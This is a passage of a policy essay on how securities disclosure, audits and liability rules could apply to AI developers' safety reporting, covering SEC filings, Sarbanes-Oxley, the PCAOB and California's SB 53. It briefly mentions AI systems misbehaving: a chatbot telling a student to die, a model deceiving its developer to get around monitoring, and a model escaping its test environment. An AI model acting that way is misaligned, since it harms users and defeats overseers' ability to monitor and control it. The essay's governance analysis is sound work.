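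Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk. A smaller Claude model repeated part of the work, but models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a human coder is more informative. Agreement between the human and Opus 5.5 was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on a sample of 100 passages, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk beforehand, and whether it disclosed that type in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

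| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not disclosed before the incident** | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful content, so the incident counts as covered. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or afterwards, so this one counts as missed. Allmendinger and colleagues describe the missed risks as "never disclosed", which is too strong, because a company could have disclosed the risk in a filing after the one they checked.

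Disclosure rates varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctions, gives false information or comes under attack, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. To test whether this gap could arise by chance because some companies list many risks, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 29% of the social harms, compared with 1% in the real data.

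Overall, companies missed 68% of the incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, they missed 99% before 2024 and still miss 96%. This fits the critics' view that companies disclose harms for which someone can make them pay. But companies seldom seem to learn from their own incidents. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a type of risk came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Most came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when many companies added AI risks at about the same time.

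The main weakness of the study is that it matches incidents by type of risk, so a vague warning can count as disclosure. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as covering an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. In 89 of 94 covered incidents checked, the filings described the kind of harm that occurred, but almost half of those matches relied on passages about the company's AI in general or about another system. The figure for covered incidents is therefore on the high side, and broader categories would raise it further. The size of the gap depends on how finely the risks are divided, but even with seven types of risk instead of 24, companies missed 42% of all incidents and 58% of social system harms.

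The sample also leaves out most incidents, since 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, is absent, as is Anthropic. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them, so some undisclosed incidents may have cost a company enough that it should have told investors.

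We can learn little from past incidents about catastrophes that haven't happened. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledged AI risks, in their annual reports or other documents. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself, although a panel of 272 experts ranked these among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. People already sue over discrimination, which may explain part of the difference.

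Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could use fines to turn more harms into financial risks. A fine after one of the worst catastrophes would add little to the company's financial risk, because the catastrophe would already have ruined it. A fine for failing to test or report could work better, since an authority can collect it before anything goes wrong, but it has to be large enough for the company to notice. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a developer starts to count as large.

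### Safety records from American mines

Lawmakers can also require companies to disclose specific facts whether or not investors would care about them. In April 2010, an accident at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the SEC to include their serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports.

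All this information was already on the website of the federal mine safety agency, so the law changed only where people would see it. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used this to measure the effect of publicity alone. It compared mines belonging to the 151 companies covered by the law with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, before and after the law took effect. At the covered companies' mines, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. But output per worker also fell in coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

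Large listed companies and the others had followed similar trends since 2000, and they had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that followed earlier accidents and applied to every mine. This makes it less likely that the disaster itself frightened the large listed companies more. Investors seem to have been part of the cause. When a company filed a notice that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised to invest in a socially responsible way.

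This is good evidence that reporting can reduce harm to people who own no shares, even when it reveals nothing new. But the mine owners were reporting the findings of federal inspectors, who visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write the citations. AI developers have no such inspectors, so a developer that had to list its own safety failures would also decide what counted as one.

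### Reporting an incident within days

The imminent-danger notices were filed on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between regular reports. In 2023 the SEC added cybersecurity incidents to the form, as Item 1.05. A company that suffers a cyberattack must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to describe what happened and the likely effect on its business. The US attorney general can allow a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety. A companion rule requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

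Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose a similar item for AI incidents. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. They found 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings between November 2022 and September 2025. Most announced deals or financial results, and about two thirds of the filings they could classify were positive in tone. They believe the cyber rule has made reports faster and easier to compare, but they don't measure the change.

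Their proposal keeps the investor test, since a company would file only if the incident had a meaningful effect on its business. *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) defends this choice, arguing that the commercial risks of AI belong in corporate filings and that stories of a runaway superintelligence do not. The test would be familiar to investors and courts, but many warnings would go unreported. For example, a developer would not have to file if a model broke out of its test environment but did no damage and cost the developer nothing. Private companies wouldn't file at all, so Strauss and colleagues also want to make it harder for companies to raise billions without taking on public reporting duties.

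### Harm thresholds in AI laws

The AI laws define risk by harm to the public. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final act adopts California's definition.

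The hypothetical pandemic easily passes the threshold of 50 deaths. But the law gives no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of the pandemic is "foreseeable and material". The developer has to decide, and two developers with the same finding could decide differently.

California's threshold for reporting an incident is lower. Developers must report any death or injury that results from losing control of a model. They must also report some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

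The European Code of Practice requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code sets no minimum number of casualties for the risks developers must assess. Developers set their own levels of acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office. A single death can be enough to require an incident report.

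California's threshold and the investor test leave out different harms. A court has allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide. Even hundreds of such deaths in separate incidents would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the lawsuits could make them material to investors. An unlikely pandemic may be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but matter little to shareholders. Both tests can miss disinformation and the concentration of power. The European Code could cover these as risks to society as a whole, but mostly in reports that the public doesn't see.

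## The audit of company accounts after Enron

Disclosure rules do little good if a company can make up the figures. American securities law therefore requires an independent accountant to audit the yearly accounts of listed companies. Auditors have sometimes approved false accounts, most famously those of Enron, and Congress responded in 2002 by changing how auditors work and who oversees them.

### What an auditor does

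A company's accounts are claims by its managers, which auditors call assertions. If the managers report that customers owe the company $200 million, they are claiming that these debts exist, that the company has the right to collect them and that customers will pay about that much. Each claim needs its own evidence. The auditor tests whether the debts exist by writing to some of the customers to ask what they owe. The auditor also looks for bills the company paid soon after the year ended, to test whether the managers have left out any of the company's own debts. A letter sent directly by a bank or customer is better evidence than a copy the company supplies.

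Auditors can't check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices and the auditor picks 60 at random. If 5% of the invoices were wrong, the sample would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean sample is good evidence against widespread error. But if managers had forged just three very large invoices, the sample would include one of them less than 2% of the time. So auditors also check the largest and riskiest items, and they test the company's internal controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment.

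At the end of the audit, the auditor gives an opinion. In an "unqualified", or clean, opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts are fair in all material respects under the accounting rules. This provides a high level of assurance, but it doesn't guarantee that every figure is right, that nobody committed fraud or that the company will survive the year. An auditor who finds a serious problem, or can't get enough evidence, can qualify the opinion, reject the accounts or decline to give an opinion.

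### Enron and its auditor

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, gave clean audit opinions on the accounts of Enron, an energy trading company in Houston. Enron had moved debts and poor investments into partnerships that it treated as separate companies, some of them run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. The rules allowed this only if outsiders put in at least 3% of the capital and bore a real risk of losing it, and at least one important partnership did not meet these conditions. In November 2001 Enron published corrected accounts for 1997 to 2000 that removed nearly $600 million of profit. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

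Andersen had known the account was risky. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. In 2000 Andersen had earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained. When the SEC began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

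Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to misstating $3.8 billion.

### Signatures

Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told Congress that he was not an accountant. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes that excuse harder to use. The chief executive and the finance chief must each certify that they have reviewed every quarterly and annual report, that it contains no material misstatement as far as they know, and that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by its managers. Under Section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it is false faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful.

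An early prosecution showed how hard it is to prove that an executive knowingly certified false accounts. Five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, a hospital company, pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had certified false accounts, but he denied knowing about the fraud and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The certification requirement probably does more good by prompting checks before the accounts are signed. Many executives now ask the managers below them to certify their own parts of the accounts first, which gives more people a reason to speak up about a figure they doubt.

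A signature could work the same way on a safety report. A named executive could certify that the report covers every dangerous-capability test the developer ran on the released model, that it leaves out no unfavourable result, and that the developer told outside evaluators about known weaknesses in the tests. Somebody inside the company knows each of these facts, and the executive would want written confirmation from each testing team before signing. A certificate that the remaining risk is "very low" would be much less useful, because few people could show that the signer didn't believe it. California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone to sign.

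### Internal controls and internal audit

Section 404 was the expensive part of the act. It requires managers to assess the company's internal controls over its accounts every year and, at larger companies, the outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. The SEC expected the managers' assessment to cost about $91,000 per company. Financial Executives International, a professional body, surveyed mostly large companies and found that the total cost in the first year averaged $4.4 million, including the auditor's fees.

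Economists disagree about whether the controls were worth the money, at least for small companies. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which they had to comply. Those above it paid much higher audit fees and reported their profits more cautiously, but on balance they lost market value. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies that were exempt from the auditor's opinion between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in fees, but that some wrongly reported that their controls were sound and lost at least $719 million in later profits because they left the weaknesses in place. The second estimate depends on guessing which companies hid their problems, but it suggests that managers' assessments are less reliable when no auditor checks them.

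Restatement counts don't settle the question because they include only errors that somebody found. Susan Scholz, in a 2008 study for the US Treasury, counted 90 restatements in 1997 and 1,577 in 2006. The number then fell by more than half within a few years. The rise may mean that companies and auditors had started to look harder, and the fall may mean that their accounts had improved. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated how many frauds stay hidden by studying Andersen's former clients, which all had to change auditors after its collapse and came under unusually close scrutiny. If these companies were no more dishonest than others, the extra fraud found among them indicates how much goes unnoticed elsewhere. On this reasoning, only about a third of frauds come to light.

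Internal auditors, employees who check the company's own procedures, do much of the work on controls. At WorldCom they uncovered the fraud. Their head, Cynthia Cooper, reported to the finance chief, who was responsible for the false entries and asked her to postpone the review. She went instead to the audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts. If internal auditors can report only to the managers under review, those managers may be able to block their work.

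*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI developers. Under the proposal, internal auditors would report to the board and could examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and the company's decisions (for example, who can override a delay to a release). Outside evaluators already examine some aspects of the model. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independently checks the surrounding systems and company decisions as a whole, or whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. The European Code of Practice moves in this direction by requiring signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for getting assurance that the company manages its risks properly.

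Audits are harder to time for AI than for company accounts. Developers release major models about every 110 days, according to figures Gomez and colleagues cite, so roughly three releases would pass between yearly audits. Findings about a model also go out of date faster than findings about a company's procedures, because people keep discovering new ways around the model's safeguards. It would make sense to audit governance yearly and check model tests at each release. Auditors would also need access to logs, code and unreleased models, which creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive access to a few internal staff and bringing in outside specialists for the rest. But staff auditors depend on the company for their careers, and a board dominated by the founder may not protect them.

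### Who pays the auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Auditors may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems or do its internal audit, which Andersen had done for Enron. The company's audit committee, not its managers, hires the auditor and must approve any other work the auditor does. But the company still pays for its own audit and can choose another firm next time.

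Defenders of this arrangement argue that a large firm wouldn't risk its reputation for one client's fees. Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. Yet Andersen kept Enron as a client even though it had thousands of others and a reputation to protect. A firm's reputation may matter less to a partner whose income depends on a single large account.

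The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the effect of the payment alone is unknown. Emissions are also easier to recheck than judgements about risk.

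AI developers also decide which evaluators get access to a model and for how long. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it can't test an unreleased model without an invitation. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings could lose its access as easily as an auditor could lose a fee. Banning evaluators from selling consulting to the developers they test would help, but the results from Gujarat suggest going further, by having a third party assign the evaluator and guaranteeing access by law.

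### Who inspects the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. They mostly pick risky audits and review the auditor's working papers. The most serious finding, called a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor didn't have enough evidence for the opinion it gave, though the accounts may still have been right. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own body, cautions in its guide *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating the findings as a complete measure of a firm's work.

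Many audits have failed this test. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives a deficiency rate of 46% for all inspected firms in 2023. At the four largest firms, the "Big Four", the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a further fall to 8% in 2025. The rate at EY, one of the four, fell from 37% to 5% in two years, which the firm attributes to spending $1 billion on technology and staff.

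CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions this improvement. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the post puts the chance that luck alone explains the drop from 2024 at about 1 in 14,000. The previous year's reports on the four firms all carried the same date, but the new ones were dated up to nine weeks apart. One possible explanation is that some firms persuaded the board to delete findings, though the post admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The inspectors may also have picked less risky audits. The results of other firms are inconclusive. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that the rate for all firms fell from 38% to 23% but rose slightly at the foreign members of the global networks. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis,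 said in October that his staff were still working out the causes.

These doubts arise because the PCAOB has lost much of its independence. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, although the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of its board members. Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB* notes that Logothetis had spent four decades at EY. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It is still working, though, and set up five specialist enforcement units in November, according to Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026).

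Germany had safeguards similar to the American ones when the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020. Managers of listed companies had to sign a declaration on the accounts, and a public authority inspected auditors. Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion in accounts in Asia. For several years its auditor, EY's German firm, accepted confirmations from a trustee instead of getting them directly from the bank. Journalists at the *Financial Times* published evidence of false accounting, and the financial regulator responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. In June 2020 EY refused to approve the accounts because the money could not be found, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. The head of the authority that oversaw auditors lost his job after it emerged that he had traded Wirecard shares.

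Checking the working papers is the part of this system that AI most clearly lacks. AI evaluators can do careless or dishonest work, just as auditors can. In an extreme case, the SEC barred the American audit firm BF Borgers in 2024 over failed audits and fabricated documents that affected more than 1,500 filings. National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports* (2026) describes a former client of the firm that filed newly audited accounts only this September. An inspector of AI evaluators could take a sample of their reports, read the original logs and run some of the tests again. *Financial Assurance* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, lists an oversight board modelled on the PCAOB among the ideas the agency received from the public. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a board should publish enough detail for outsiders to notice if it becomes lenient.

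### Audit duties for AI developers

Only Illinois's SB 315 will require AI developers to be audited. A company that becomes a large developer has 90 days before the requirement applies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and identifies any material deviations. This resembles a section 404 audit of internal controls more than an audit of accounts. A developer could pass by following its procedures even if the conclusions in its safety reports were too favorable.

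The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer pays the auditor, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that payment can't depend on the results and that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, reads this as excluding any interest beyond payment for the audit, which would seem to rule out consulting. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

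Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. No comparable rules exist for frontier AI safety, so the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. That could become a first step towards inspection, but the measure doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

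The remaining commitments are voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for a board committee, external auditors and internal controls, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the same month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see internal models long before a yearly auditor would. But they might also grow close to the staff they work with, and either company could dismiss them.

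Anthropic and OpenAI could make the promise harder to break by writing it into their safety frameworks, which SB 53 requires them to follow, though they could change the frameworks later.

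## Liability for false statements and the safe harbor for forecasts

Investors can sue over false statements that auditors miss, which gives a company a reason to check its claims. The threat of a lawsuit can also lead the company to say less, especially about the future, because forecasts may turn out to be wrong. Congress tried to address this in 1995 by shielding forecasts from many private lawsuits. AI safety reports raise the same problem because they combine test results with predictions about how people will use a model.

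### What a plaintiff must prove

The stricter of the two main American rules covers the registration statement, which a company files before it sells new shares or bonds to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, codified as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, buyers can sue if the document contained a material misstatement or omitted a material fact it should have included. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or, usually, that they relied on the document. But they must show that their shares came from that offering, which is hard once older shares trade alongside the new ones.

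The company is liable even for an honest mistake, unless it proves that the buyer already knew the truth. Directors, the banks that sell the shares, and experts such as auditors can also be liable, but they have a "due diligence" defence. They are not liable if they investigated as carefully as a prudent person would in managing their own property and had good grounds to believe what they read. A court applied this test in a 1968 case about BarChris, a bankrupt builder of bowling alleys. It rejected the defence of a director who had joined the board about a month before the company sold its bonds, because he had relied on his colleagues' assurances and had not investigated anything himself.

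Suppose a buyer pays $20 a share in an offering, and the shares are worth $12 when she sues over a misstatement. She can recover $8 a share. If the company proves that $3 of the fall had other causes, she gets $5. Someone who later paid $25 for the same shares can recover no more than she can, because damages are calculated from the purchase price or the offering price, whichever is lower.

Rule 10b-5 is much broader. Its text, in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), prohibits false and misleading statements by anyone "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". That can include a press release, an interview or a web page. But an investor who sues has to prove more:

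- The statement was false or misleading.
- The error was material.
- The defendant intended to deceive, or recklessly ignored an obvious danger of misleading people.
- The investor relied on the statement.
- The deception caused the investor's loss.

State of mind is usually the hardest element to establish. Since 1995, investors have had to set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand the company's internal documents. Reliance is easier to prove if the company is listed. Courts presume that the price in an efficient market reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who trades at that price relies indirectly on those statements. Investors in a private company generally have to show that they relied on the statement themselves.

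### Opinions, silence and vague praise

Safety reports contain many opinions, such as Anthropic's "very low" risk grades. The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11.

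The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, not knowing that a rival has just launched a better one. Her statement is false, but she would have told the truth if she had said only that she believed the televisions had the highest resolution.

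An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact, such as a claim that a company's televisions use a patented technology. It can also mislead by leaving out how the speaker arrived at it. An investor who reads that a company believes it is obeying the law will assume that it made a serious legal inquiry and didn't ignore the answer. One of Omnicare's lawyers had allegedly warned that a contract carried "a heightened risk", so the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare should have disclosed more. A company doesn't have to mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that calls a risk very low doesn't have to be right, but readers can expect that it ran relevant tests and that its own experts didn't reject the conclusion.

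Omissions are harder to challenge than false statements. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had shrunk, and its share price fell by 41%. Investors argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that leaving out required information can support a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out required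 information, and Section 11 covers such omissions in registration statements.

Courts also dismiss lawsuits over praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna, which had praised its own integrity and commitment to compliance while its compliance was poor. Courts would probably also treat a developer's statement that it takes safety seriously as puffery.

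### The 1995 safe harbor

Companies complained in the early 1990s that lawyers sued them whenever they missed a forecast and their share price fell. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which it passed over President Clinton's veto. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is not liable in a private lawsuit for a forward-looking statement if any of these conditions holds:

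- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could lead to a different result.
- The statement was immaterial.
- The investor can't prove that the person who made the statement, or the executive who made or approved it for the company, actually knew it was false or misleading.

A parallel section of the U.S. Code applies the same conditions to lawsuits under Rule 10b-5. Because one condition is enough, a company with good warnings can escape liability even if its executives knew that the forecast was false. A company with poor warnings can also escape it if investors fail to show that the executives knew. In May 2001 American Express told investors that it expected much smaller losses on its risky bonds for the rest of the year, but in July it announced a charge of $826 million. In 2010 an appeals court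 doubted that the company's warning was specific enough but still ruled against the investors, because they had not shown that the executives knew the forecast was wrong.

To count as meaningful, a warning has to describe things that could realistically make the company's forecast wrong, although it doesn't have to list all of them. Congress did not want standard disclaimers to qualify. Judges can find it hard to tell whether a warning meets this standard. Baxter, a medical products company, missed its growth forecast in 2002, and investors sued. In 2004 an appeals court refused to dismiss the lawsuit at an early stage, because without Baxter's internal documents nobody could tell whether the company had named the main risks it knew about. The law firm Paul, Weiss described fears that companies would forecast less if each forecast could lead to an expensive search of their files, but concluded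 that the safe harbor had survived the decision.

The safe harbor has large gaps. It protects only companies that already report to the SEC, and it doesn't cover initial public offerings (a company's first sale of shares to the public) or forecasts in audited accounts. Investors have no record against which to judge a new company's forecasts. In 2020 and 2021, many start-ups avoided a normal offering by merging with a listed shell company, and published very ambitious forecasts. The SEC removed such shell companies' access to the safe harbor in 2024. The SEC can sue over a forecast whether or not the safe harbor applies.

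Companies outside the safe harbor have two weaker protections. An SEC rule from 1979 protects forecasts in official filings, including first registration statements, if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Courts have also developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which holds that a forecast with specific enough warnings cannot mislead a reasonable investor. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can also use this doctrine. In 1993 an appeals court used it to dismiss a lawsuit by people who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also warned that the casino had no operating history and that nobody had run one of that size in Atlantic City.

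### More forecasts and standard warnings

Companies seem to have published more forecasts after the 1995 act. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied computer and drug companies, which investors often sued, and found that more of them published sales and earnings forecasts after the act. The increase was larger among companies with a higher risk of being sued, which makes it more likely that the act caused it. But the study covered only a few industries in the first year after the act, and SEC staff reported in 1997 that many companies were still reluctant to say much more about the future than before.

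The warnings are more disappointing. Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu (2021) found that courts and the SEC were less likely to criticise companies' risk warnings as inadequate if the warnings were long and full of standard wording. Lawyers therefore have good reason to protect their clients by adding more general paragraphs. The SEC's 2005 requirement to publish such warnings did have some benefit. Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) found that companies with a low risk of being sued had previously published fewer and less readable warnings than others, but largely caught up afterwards.

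Before the SEC issued guidance on cyber risks in 2011, companies that warned about them were more likely to suffer a breach later. Allmendinger and colleagues recount that this link weakened once the guidance led companies to include the warning regardless of their exposure. If almost every company warns of a breach, investors can't use the presence of a warning to pick out the vulnerable ones. The wording can still help, since Tawei Wang, Karthik Kannan and Jackie Ulmer (2013) found that companies that described what they were doing about cyber risks were less likely to report breaches later.

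AI warnings are becoming boilerplate too. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues also examined 845 incidents of a kind that the company had already warned about. In 45% of cases the company left the warning unchanged, and in another 44% it edited the text without adding anything about that type of risk. Only 2.7% of the incidents led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm involved. In one of these revisions, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash.

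A risk warning can become misleading once the risk has materialised. In 2018 Google discovered that a software fault had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet, Google's parent company, referred investors to its earlier warnings about such risks and gave no sign that anything had changed. In 2021 an appeals court allowed investors to sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it warned that its safeguards "may" fail when it knew that they already had.

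### Sorting a safety report

Suppose a listed developer publishes a safety report containing the passage in the first column of the table, read from top to bottom. The third column assumes that investors lost money and that the statement was material to them.

| Sentence | Type | Securities law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We gave the released model 200 questions about biological weapons, and it answered 62 correctly." | Fact | Liable if the developer knew the figure was wrong or was reckless | Liable unless the statement was sincere and reasonable |
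| "We believe it gives novices no significant help." | Opinion | Liable if the developer doesn't believe it or hides a weak basis for it | Same exception |
| "We expect our filters to block 99% of dangerous requests next year." | Forecast | Usually protected | Same exception |
| "We will withdraw the model if outside testers find that it has crossed our threshold." | Commitment | Liable if the developer never meant to keep it | Liable for breaking it, if it is part of the safety framework |
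| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Vague praise | Not liable | Probably not liable |

If the testers had used an earlier version of the model through an honest mistake, reporting the figure would not violate Rule 10b-5. It would violate Section 11 if the developer had copied the figure into a registration statement. Under SB 53, the outcome would depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable care to check the version.

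The opinion could mislead readers even if everyone at the company believed it. Readers would assume that the developer had tested whether novices could use the model's answers. If the developer had only asked the model exam questions, or if its own biologists had disagreed with the opinion, it would have to disclose that.

The forecast may not qualify for the 1995 safe harbor. The act defines forward-looking statements mainly as financial projections and statements about future economic performance or management's plans, including plans for products. It is unclear whether a prediction about how well a filter will work counts as a plan, though the SEC could add such predictions to the definition by rule. If the developer had written that its filters "will continue to" block 99% of dangerous requests, it would also be claiming that they do so now. Courts can separate that claim about the present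 from the forecast and leave the claim unprotected.

### False statements in AI laws

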